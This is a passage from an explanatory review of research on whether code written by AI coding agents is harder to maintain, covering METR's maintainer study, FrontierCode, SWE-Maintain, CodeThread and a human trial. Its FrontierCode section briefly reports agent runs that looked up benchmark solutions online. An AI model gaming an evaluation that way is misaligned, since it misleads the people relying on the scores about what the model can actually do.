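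| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict pass rate | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

Orlanski and colleagues say in their abstract that both scores were initially up to a third lower. That is about right for verbosity but too low for erosion, which was 34% to 57% lower on average over the runs. Two of the three models started with better code, but it got worse as the checkpoints went on. Only GPT 5.4 finished with better scores than it began with.

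The lower scores are not very surprising, since the prompt lists much of what the scores count. The cleaner code brought no visible benefit, which is more interesting. If erosion were a major reason why later checkpoints fail or cost more, halving it should have helped, yet no model passed more checkpoints under the strict rule and all three cost more to run. The prompt could have had drawbacks that hid a benefit, for example if the agents put effort into tidying that would otherwise have gone into edge cases. The size of GPT 5.5's drop is also uncertain, because there was only one run per model and prompt.

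### Testing the scores against later work

A more direct test is whether code with a worse score causes more trouble at the next checkpoint. Orlanski and colleagues calculated how strongly erosion and several simpler measures correlate with that trouble.

| Measure | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Share of cloned lines | −0.042 | 0.114 |
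| Highest complexity of any function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Total lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion had almost no relationship with whether the next checkpoint passed and only a weak one with its cost. Line count predicted both better. Changing the erosion threshold to 8 or 12, or giving length more or less weight, didn't help much. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, likewise found that static measures mostly didn't explain later failures.

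Evidence from human projects is more favourable. Tornhill and Borg studied 30,737 files in 39 company codebases. Files with low CodeHealth had 15 times as many defects as those with high scores, and resolving an issue in them took 124% more development time. But some code is difficult however well someone writes it. Code that calculates tax, for example, may be complex and slow to change because tax law is complicated. If so, tidying it would save less time than these figures suggest. The companies were also CodeScene customers, and Tornhill worked at CodeScene, as Borg later did.

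He et al. followed projects over time, so each project served as its own baseline, which partly addresses this problem. They compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to 1,380 similar projects that had not. After adoption, total cognitive complexity rose by 41.6% and SonarQube's warnings by 30.3%, relative to the levels predicted from the comparison projects. Duplication didn't change by a statistically significant amount. Much of the extra complexity came from codebase growth, but about 9% remained after the researchers adjusted for it.

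Their data also suggest that complexity slows later work. In their model, a 1% rise in a project's complexity led to about 0.7% fewer new lines of code in the following month. New lines are a crude measure of progress, though, since a developer who removes duplicated code may add very few. Most of these projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, so they used much weaker agents than current ones.

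How much code structure matters seems to depend heavily on the strength of the model that receives the code. Borg and colleagues gave models 5,000 short Python programs from coding competitions and asked them to refactor each one, which means reorganising the code without changing what it does. They then ran tests to check that each program still worked. All the programs had between 60 and 120 lines, so length could not explain much of the result. Five mid-sized models broke healthy programs less often than unhealthy ones, by 9 to 15 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model they used, broke 13% of healthy programs and 16% of unhealthy ones. When it ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it broke 4% and 5%. These two setups refactored a smaller sample of 1,000 programs, and neither difference was statistically significant. Claude Code also mostly made cautious changes,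 such as renaming variables.

Even for the mid-sized models, CodeHealth was a poor guide to individual programs. Borg and colleagues combined it with program length and a measure of the model's uncertainty. Given one program that broke and one that didn't, the combination would rank them correctly only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A team would learn little from the score about whether its current agent will struggle with a particular file. A low score may still be a useful warning if people will have to maintain the file.

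Static measures are most useful for following one codebase over time. He and colleagues scored about 2,000 projects every month for a year and a half, which would be impractical with human reviewers. Comparing a project with its own past also avoids some of the trouble with thresholds, because a sudden change is informative even if nobody knows what the right level is. The main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote became more complex at every checkpoint after the first, so anyone charting its complexity would have had a reason to look at it long before it reached 240 lines. They would still have had to read the function to decide whether splitting it would make the next option easier to add.

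## Asking maintainers and clients whether they would accept the work

In an acceptance review, someone who would have to use or maintain an output decides whether to accept it. For code, this person is usually a maintainer, a developer who is responsible for a project and chooses which changes go into it. For commissioned work, it is the client. A reviewer can object to anything, including a fault that nobody anticipated. For example, the maintainer of the shop's code could refuse the euro feature because it contains eleven copies of the conversion formula.

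Reviewers estimate a change's downstream usability by reading it, because nobody has tried to build on it yet. A sensible maintainer accepts the change if keeping it looks better than sending it back or rewriting it from scratch.

### METR's merge study

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, compared the tests in SWE-bench Verified with the decisions of maintainers. It recruited four maintainers by cold email. Two worked on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation builder) and one on pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches (sets of code changes) by AI agents using five models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The problems came from a pool of 95 of the benchmark's 500, and each agent had one attempt at a problem.

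METR put each patch into a private copy of the project as it stood when the problem was new. The maintainers then reviewed the patch on GitHub, much as they would any other pull request. They either accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to something they would merge.

The maintainers didn't know who had written each patch, although some may have guessed from an agent's style or remembered the original fix. METR told them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any, and deleted leftover debugging files before the review. Both decisions favoured the agents. Seeing the same problem several times, with a different model's patch each time, didn't make the maintainers noticeably harsher or more lenient.

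#### The human baseline

The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and that the projects had really merged. They accepted only 68% of these. Most of the rest must have been close, because the maintainers judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to mergeable on average. METR took 68% as the score that good work could expect from these reviewers and divided every model's result by it:

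$\text{adjusted acceptance} = \dfrac{\text{share of patches accepted}}{0.68}$

A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. Patches that failed the benchmark's tests counted as rejected.

On average, the agents' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 57.6% of problems and that maintainers accepted about 22.7%, or 33.4% after the adjustment.

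There is clearly a gap, but the adjusted figure of 24 points is a rough estimate because the 68% baseline comes from only 47 human patches. That baseline has a margin of error of about 13 points in either direction, which METR's standard error leaves out. If the true baseline were 55%, the gap would shrink to about 16 points, and if it were 81%, the gap would grow to about 30.

METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as good enough if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The agents' scores under it were still only about half their test scores, so maintainers' fussiness over final details can't explain most of the gap.

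#### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers' reasons fell into three main groups. Some patches didn't solve the problem or had bugs, some broke other parts of the project, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The first two groups are errors that the tests missed.

The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which its patches passed the tests but didn't do what the problem required. Claude 4 Opus had hardly any more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many problems where the older model had failed the tests, Claude 4 Opus wrote a patch that fell short only on quality. A team that looked only at the acceptance rate would miss this improvement, even though a patch with poor style is usually easier to fix than one that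 doesn't work. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly by writing better code. GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models on quality.

METR also expressed the gap as a time horizon, which is how long a task would take a person if an agent succeeds at tasks of that length half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. These figures are less reliable than the gap in percentage points because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, so METR had to extrapolate.

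#### Whether the gap is growing

Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance, but the evidence for this trend is weak. A positive figure in the last column of the table means that test scores rose faster. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Patches included | Gap, in points | Difference in yearly gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that led when released | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
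| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap appears in every row, but the trend disappears without GPT-5 and reverses for scikit-learn. The gap is more than twice as large for pytest as for scikit-learn. This difference could reflect the project or the reviewer, since one person judged all the pytest patches.

#### Limits of the study

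METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The study measures how often a first draft is ready to merge. A team that lets its agent revise would care more about how many rounds of review a patch needs and how long each round takes. METR suggests that future work measure the time to a finished patch.

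The reviewers also couldn't run the patches through the automated tests and style checks that projects usually apply to each pull request, though METR told them the patches had passed tests. The models are old, too. Claude 4.5 Sonnet came out in 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since, so the 24 points shouldn't be applied to current agents.

The changes were small too, with the human patches averaging about 17 lines. An earlier METR study, published in 2025, looked at changes averaging more than 500 lines, but covered only 18 tasks and one model. METR's own staff reviewed the code, and they knew that an AI had written it. The later study is better evidence about whether maintainers would accept a patch, but only for small fixes.

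### How FrontierCode makes the judgement repeatable

METR's method requires maintainers to read a new set of patches whenever a new model comes out. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, collects maintainers' judgement once and reuses it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and set the criteria a change would have to meet before they merged it.

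The instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. The agent also gets the project's general guidelines on testing and style. It has to work out the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

A criterion can be blocking or non-blocking. A blocking criterion is one that a maintainer would insist on, such as correct behaviour or an acceptable speed. Non-blocking criteria cover matters such as readability, which affect the score but wouldn't necessarily stop a merge. If $x_i$ is 1 when a change meets criterion $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion, the score works roughly like this:

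$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change fails any blocking criterion} \\ \dfrac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the shop's maintainer treats correct charges and a single shared conversion formula as blocking criteria, and gives clear names and comments a smaller weight. A change with eleven copies of the formula then scores 0 even if its names are good, while one that meets both blocking criteria but has poor names might score 0.8.

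#### Grading a change

The benchmark checks each kind of criterion in a different way.

| What the maintainer wants to know | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the change solve the problem? | Runs the maintainer's tests |
| Does the project still build and follow its style rules? | Runs the project's own commands |
| Do the agent's new tests detect the problem? | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
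| Does the change stay within its scope? | Limits the files and the number of lines it may touch |
| Is the code well designed and readable? | Has a language model grade it against written instructions |

Running the agent's tests on the original code exposes tests that don't check the agent's change. If an agent adds euro payments and then writes a test that charges a customer in dollars, the test will pass both before and after the change, so it would pass even if euro payments didn't work. However, this method can miss some of these tests. A test that calls a newly added function will fail on the old code because the function isn't there, even if the test never checks the result.

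Scope limits check whether an agent has changed more than it was asked to. If a patch for a small fix also reorganises three unrelated files, the maintainer has to read those changes too. Where counting the changed files or lines is too crude, a language model checks whether the change stays within a particular part of a file, such as one function.

Ordinary tests often reject good solutions over superficial details. The maintainer's test may call a function `convert_currency` when the agent has named it `to_euros`. Lu and colleagues built a tool in which a language model edits the tests, or sometimes the application code, so that the two match. The tool then runs the tests. It can accept many valid designs this way, but a model that changes more than names could also hide a real fault.

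To find weak criteria, each task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid but unusual solution to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it. The author must also write four solutions of different quality and check that their scores are spread between 0 and 100%. Lu and colleagues report a false positive rate (the rate at which wrong solutions pass) 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, though elsewhere in the same announcement they apply the 81% to misclassifications in general. Cognition keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't check the figure.

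#### The LOG_WARNING task

One task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project in which separate pieces of code printed warnings. The maintainer wanted a single function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the message to standard error, the channel programs use for errors and warnings. The agent had to write the function and use it for every warning in the codebase.

Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer required the whole message to go through the new function, which in simplified form looks like this:

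```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n"
              << "Other tools may need them.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and printed the others directly:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other tools may need them.\n";
```

In C++, `std::cerr` is standard error, so both versions print the same text. They will differ only if someone changes `LOG_WARNING()`, for example to write to a log file. The maintainer's version will then put the whole warning in the file, while the agent's version will put the first line there and leave the second on the screen. The developer will have to find and fix every warning written this way.

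No test of the program's current behaviour could find this fault, because its effect depends on a change that nobody has made yet. But the criterion is blocking, so the agent's work scores 0, the same as a program that crashes. That seems harsh, because a reviewer could point out the fault in one comment and the change may never happen. Another maintainer could reasonably have made the criterion non-blocking, and the agent would then have received most of the marks.

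#### Scores so far

FrontierCode first reported results for all 150 tasks, the hardest 100 and the hardest 50. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led on all three sets, scoring 51.8%, 34.3% and 13.4% respectively. On the hardest 50, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at each effort setting and reported its average score at its best setting.

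These scores are now out of date. Version 1.1 of the benchmark gives zero to runs that looked up the solution online, according to *FrontierCode 1.1*, a description by the AI research organisation Epoch AI. By October 2026, the best score on the hardest 100 tasks in that version was 54.6%.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark on October 27. Compared with version 1.1, its tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the instructions mention only one place. The table shows each model at its best effort setting.

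| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The top two models lost about 10 points, and the other six lost between 19 and 27. Kimi K3 scores less than half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 on the larger tasks with stricter criteria, though on version 1.1 a team might have taken it for a slightly weaker substitute. Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models in November, after these results.

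Cognition has a commercial interest in the benchmark because it sells a coding agent, Devin, and has its own model, SWE-2. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model with its FrontierCode 1.1 score, which was within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's at a much lower price. On the new version, SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among the eight models in the table. That is mildly reassuring, but a test on which every agent still does badly could also benefit a company that sells improvements to agents.

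FrontierCode's standard is also stricter than the one projects apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, and Cognition says its checks often found subtle faults in the merged code. Even if maintainers would approve any change that meets the criteria, as Lu and colleagues claim, they may also approve many that don't, so a score of 45.5% doesn't mean that projects would reject more than half of the agent's work.

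### Accepting whole freelance projects

A client who commissions a project has to decide whether the finished work is worth paying for. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, applies this standard to AI agents. It gives them real projects that freelancers had completed for pay and counts how often the agent's result is judged at least as good as the freelancer's.

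The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared. About a year later, in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The same table lists Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%, roughly eight times the original best score.

Comparing each result with a professional's work on the same project gives each one a human standard, whereas METR had to estimate one from 47 patches. But matching a professional isn't quite the same as being acceptable to a client, who might take slightly worse work for a tenth of the price, or reject work of professional quality because it doesn't suit their taste. Clients can also usually ask for revisions.

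When an agent succeeds on 41.3% of projects, someone still has to find the good results among the bad. If a client needs an hour to judge each project, they will spend about 2.4 hours reviewing for each usable result (1 ÷ 0.413). At a 2.5% success rate, it would have been 40 hours. A client who can spot bad work in a few minutes might find either agent useful, while one who has to test everything thoroughly may still prefer a freelancer.

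An organisation can also judge agents on work it needs done. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own operations. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. The tasks and judges differed from those behind the 41.3%, so the two results don't contradict each other. Hong's result does suggest that a team should try an agent on the team's own work before relying on either one.

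### When the tests reject good work

Comparing acceptance with test scores makes sense only if work that fails the tests is usually bad, and the evidence on this is mixed. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, on 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix, but the sample was small and not random. Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were flawed in some way. OpenAI's later audit found enough tests that reject working solutions to imply that at least 16% of the benchmark's problems are flawed.

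SWE-Bench Pro seems to be worse. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Five software engineers also reviewed each one separately. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and no longer recommends the benchmark.

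Some tests reject good work because they require a detail that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular way of implementing a feature. Others check so little that incomplete work passes. Some instructions also leave out a requirement or point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. OpenAI attributes much of the trouble to the long discussions between developers that often led to a change. An agent that sees only the final instructions may have no way to know what the developers agreed.

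The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%. The leading model must therefore have passed some broken tasks, either because their tests were too lenient or because it matched a detail it had not been told, perhaps by guessing correctly or by having seen the original solution in training.

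None of this changes METR's main result. To close the 24-point gap, maintainers would have had to accept nearly 40% of the patches that failed the tests, about the same rate as for patches that passed. Overly strict tests also would not affect the finding that maintainers rejected many patches that passed.

### How far to trust the reviewers

The maintainers rejected a third of the code that their own projects had merged, so their judgment is an imperfect standard. Some of those rejections probably came from differences in taste. Others may have been correct, because the original reviewers missed something or the project has since become stricter. METR can't separate these explanations because each patch had only one reviewer, even in scikit-learn, where two maintainers divided the patches between them. Giving both the same 30 patches would have shown how often they disagreed.

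Reviewers also disagree about what is wrong. In OpenAI's audit, the engineers' labels overlapped with the agents' in 74% of the cases the agents flagged. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. If a team uses reasons for rejection to decide what its coding agent should improve, it should probably have at least two people label a sample first.

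Standards also change over time. METR warns that maintainers may expect different things from code as agents write and review more of it. A project might relax its style rules if no person will read the code, or tighten them if its volunteers have too many submissions to check. FrontierCode avoids some of this variation by fixing the criteria in advance, so that models tested months apart face the same standard. But the criteria will slowly go out of date, and a maintainer's mistake in writing one will affect every model's score until someone notices.

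A bigger weakness is that reviewers accept or reject the work before anyone has used it. The maintainers in METR's study never had to add a feature to the patches they accepted, and FrontierCode ends once the criteria have been checked. Maintainers' experience probably makes them better at predicting trouble than a count of branches or duplicated lines. But experts can be wrong about what will help them. The doctors in Belz's review preferred graphs but made better diagnoses from written descriptions. Maintainers might likewise insist on conventions that make no difference to the next developer, or approve tidy code that is awkward to extend.

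METR's patches would be a good starting point for checking this. Several models solved the same problems and passed the same tests, but the maintainers accepted only some of their patches. Researchers could give accepted and rejected patches to developers who hadn't seen them, ask for the same further change, and compare how long it took and how often it worked. If the accepted patches were no easier to extend, the maintainers' approval would be a poor guide to downstream usability.

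## Testing code by giving the next task to another agent or developer

Researchers have begun testing code by having a developer or agent extend it, but they have compared code by who wrote it, not by whether a maintainer accepted it. In the basic design, the same recipient gets a person's version and an agent's version of the same code, with the same next task and the same tests. For the shop, a researcher could ask one coding agent to add pounds to a developer's euro code and to an agent's euro code, then run identical tests on the two results. The task's difficulty affects both runs, so a consistent difference between them must come from the inherited code.

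Let $Y_i^A$ be 1 if the recipient completes task $i$ starting from the agent's code and 0 if it doesn't, and let $Y_i^H$ be the same for the human's code. The effect of inheriting agent code is the average difference over $n$ tasks:

$\Delta = \dfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i^A - Y_i^H\right)$

Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the recipient completes 45 with both versions, 36 with neither, 12 with only the human's version and 7 with only the agent's version. The completion rate with the agent's version is lower by (12 − 7)/100, or 5 percentage points. Only the 19 tasks with different outcomes affect this figure, and some of those differ by luck, so measuring a loss of a few points takes hundreds of tasks.

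### CodeThread: turning one issue into two tasks

CodeThread, which Patel and colleagues introduced in June 2026, turns each issue in an existing coding benchmark into two dependent tasks:

1. The researchers delete the bodies of the functions that the task concerns, leaving only their names and inputs.
2. A language model writes a description of what each function should do, and an agent writes the missing code from it. The human version is the project's original code.
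3. The agent's version goes forward only if it passes every test that the original code passed and still fails the tests for the benchmark issue. As far as the tests can tell, it has then restored the old behaviour without solving the next task in advance.
4. The agent gets the original issue twice, once with the human version and once with its own.

Patel and colleagues began with 1,377 issues from four benchmarks, covering ten programming languages. They tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, with one run per model and version. The table covers the 406 issues on which all four models' code passed the filter. It shows the change in each model's success rate, in percentage points, when the model inherited its own code instead of the human's. The bottom row pools the four benchmarks.

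| Benchmark and number of issues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench, 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All, 406 | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

The largest drop was 13.1 points, with GLM 4.7 solving 34 fewer of the 259 SWE-Bench Pro issues. Most of the exceptions are tiny. Claude's gain of 6.2 points on FeatBench is one issue out of 16, and GPT-5's gain on SWE-bench Multilingual is one out of 32. GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points, the second-worst result in the table by points, is also only two issues. Over all 406 issues, GPT-5 solved 187 from each version.

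Across the four models, the success rate was 51.2% when starting from human code and 45.8% when starting from agent code, a loss of about 5.5 points. The average loss was 8.2 points on refactoring tasks and 4.1 on bug fixes.

#### Looking for the cause

Including issues that only some of the models had in common, the two versions led to different outcomes in 454 cases. The human version succeeded in 292 of them and the agent version in 162, a split very unlikely to arise by chance alone.

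Patel and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to the 405 cases with complete data. This model estimates how each of several features changes the odds that only the human version succeeded. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that the feature raised those odds.

| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's first version changed input checks or error handling | 1.83 | 1.15 to 2.92 |
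| Second change added more code when built on the agent's version | 1.88 | 1.02 to 3.46 |
| Other models found the issue easier | 1.42 | 1.12 to 1.78 |
| Agent's first version had higher cyclomatic complexity | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Agent's first version had higher cognitive complexity | 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.48 |
| Agent's first version was longer | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |

Changes to input checks and error handling are easy to miss. In one Python project, the human's function rejects a call with two lists, while the agent's accepts the call and builds a result. In its second change, the agent edited a different function, so the fault remained until a test for the next issue exposed it. In a TypeScript project, the agent gave a menu option a "disabled" property that the human version lacks, so clicking the option no longer opened its dialog box. The agent copied this behaviour to a new option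 in the second task, and all nine follow-up tests failed.

The structural measures had no clear effect, but their intervals are wide enough to include a moderate one. The length of the second change is also weak evidence, because an agent that struggles for any reason may write more code.

A language model labelled the changes in behaviour. A person checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 48 of them on the distinction used in the regression. A second model's labels gave a similar odds ratio of 1.70. The regression still explains little about which version succeeds, with a pseudo-R² of 0.069 on a scale from 0 (no explanatory value) to 1 (perfect prediction).

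Patel and colleagues also had a model examine 262 of the failures on agent code individually. The changed behaviour was still present after the second task in 86% of them, but the model linked it to the failing test in only 54 (20.6%). Without those 54 cases, the human version would still lead by 238 to 162. Changed behaviour that the model could link to a failing test therefore accounts for roughly two fifths of the net loss, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

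### SWE-Maintain: building on several changes in a row

CodeThread filters out agent code that fails its first set of tests, but a project that an agent maintains for months may well contain such code. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark that includes code that fails these tests.

SWE-Maintain contains 100 episodes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Each episode is a series of three real changes, such as a bug fix followed by two new features. The agent does the second and third tasks twice, once building on the developers' earlier changes and once on its own. It begins every task in a fresh session, so only the code carries over, and it never sees the tests.

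Before using an episode, Pan and colleagues applied the developers' three changes in order and confirmed that the tests for earlier tasks kept passing, except for a few that a later change had deliberately made obsolete. So if one of the tests that kept passing fails in a run that builds on the agent's history, the agent's work must be at fault.

The experiment covered five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This gave 1,996 paired attempts at a second or third task. On the first task, both runs start from identical code, so any difference is due to chance. The runs that would go on to build the agent's history scored 1.8 points higher on that task, which gives a rough idea of how much noise to expect.

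On the later tasks, agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own history than when they built on the developers'. The gap appeared in all ten combinations of system and model, and it grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. When Pan and colleagues also required the tests from earlier tasks to pass, the gap was 14.0 points, with a success rate of 33.6% from the developers' history and 19.6% from the agents' own. Under this stricter requirement, no combination completed all three tasks in more than 24% of episodes.

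#### Inherited failures

An inherited failure is a fault already present in the work a recipient starts from. To find out whether such faults caused the loss, Pan and colleagues split the pairs by whether the agent's own code already failed a test from an earlier task. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Agent's code at the start of the task | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and all earlier tests pass |
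|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | −5.6 (−7.2 to −4.1) | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | −7.6 (−9.7 to −5.6) | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 (−4.0 to +1.1) | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
| Passes, and next task not already solved | 619 | −1.1 (−3.8 to +1.6) | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

The agents inherited a failing test in 68% of cases, and these cases account for about 5.1 of the 5.6 points lost on new tasks. The 21.9-point loss is partly due to how success is defined, since an agent that inherits a failing test has to make it pass to count as successful. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, and they couldn't see the tests. Only 1.9% of the attempts that began with a failing test ended with every test passing.

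The 7.6-point loss on the new task is more informative because it excludes the old failures. In python_unidiff, a project that reads lists of code changes, Claude Code had to add a function that accepts text. Its code dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines, and failed the hidden tests. The next task was to let another part of the program accept text as well. The agent solved this task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it reused the faulty line-splitting and failed again.

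Some inherited failures may be due more to the tests than to the code. In 26% of them, the agent's code lacked a name or form of function that the tests required, though an agent could reasonably have chosen a different one. In another 28%, the agent had produced no valid change. When the earlier tests failed only because the code gave wrong results, the loss on the new task was still 4.4 points.

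#### Code that passes its earlier tests

Once the inherited code passed all earlier tests, the disadvantage was no longer measurable. When Pan and colleagues also removed tasks that the agent's earlier work had already solved, agents did 2.7 points better starting from their own history, with an interval of −0.5 to +6.1. The researchers conclude that any disadvantage is no larger than half a point, but that holds only for the measure that includes earlier tests. For the new task alone, the interval includes a loss of up to 3.8 points.

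Code that passes its tests can still break later work. In parse_crontab, a library for reading schedules, the developers added Python 3 support by defining some missing names for the whole file. Claude Code replaced the old names only where its task used them. Its version passed the tests for that task and the next. But the developers' later code relied on the file-wide definitions, and when Claude Code attempted the third task on top of its own version, eight of ten tests failed because those names didn't exist. This was slightly unfair to the agent, because the developers had written the later code to fit their own solution, but any team that merges work from several authors can run into the same problem.

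In 36 of the 619 cases, the agent succeeded only when building on the developers' history, and in 53 it succeeded only when building on its own. Pan and colleagues looked for properties of the agent's earlier changes, such as size and cognitive complexity, that might explain the 36 cases, but found none. With so few cases, they could easily have missed one. They did find that an agent was more likely to gain from its own history if its earlier change had touched functions that the next task needed.

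### A trial with human recipients

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg and colleagues reported an experiment in which people did both tasks. It ran from October 2024 to January 2025, before coding agents were common. Of the 151 people who completed it, 95% were professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, with or without an AI assistant. The most popular assistants were GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and nobody handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received a randomly chosen solution and added another feature to it without AI.

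| | Inherited AI-assisted code | Inherited unassisted code |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 40 | 35 |
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth afterwards | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines covered by tests | 70% | 70% |
| Average self-rated productivity, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The new developers found the AI-assisted code no harder to extend, but the estimate for completion time is very imprecise, with an interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower.

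The trial was smaller than intended. Its preregistered plan, *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2024), called for at least 64 developers in each group of the second phase. With 75 in total, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations, which is fairly large, and only a 17% chance of detecting one of 0.2. CodeThread's 5.5-point loss, on a success rate near 50%, is equivalent to about 0.11 standard deviations, so the trial would probably have missed an effect of that size.

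Several other features of the trial could have hidden a negative effect. Only solutions that passed the acceptance tests went on to the second phase, so nobody inherited code known to be broken. Two thirds of the developers assigned to the second phase never submitted a working solution. Most may have been too busy, but anyone who gave up because the inherited code was confusing would not appear in the completion times. About half of all participants took breaks, and many of them had to estimate how long they had worked. Some participants found the second task trivial, and one said it took fewer than ten lines of code.

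The study randomly assigned who received which code, but not who used AI to write it. Developers in the AI group had said they preferred to work with an assistant, and fewer of them were advanced Java programmers. Borg and colleagues adjusted for this in part of their analysis.

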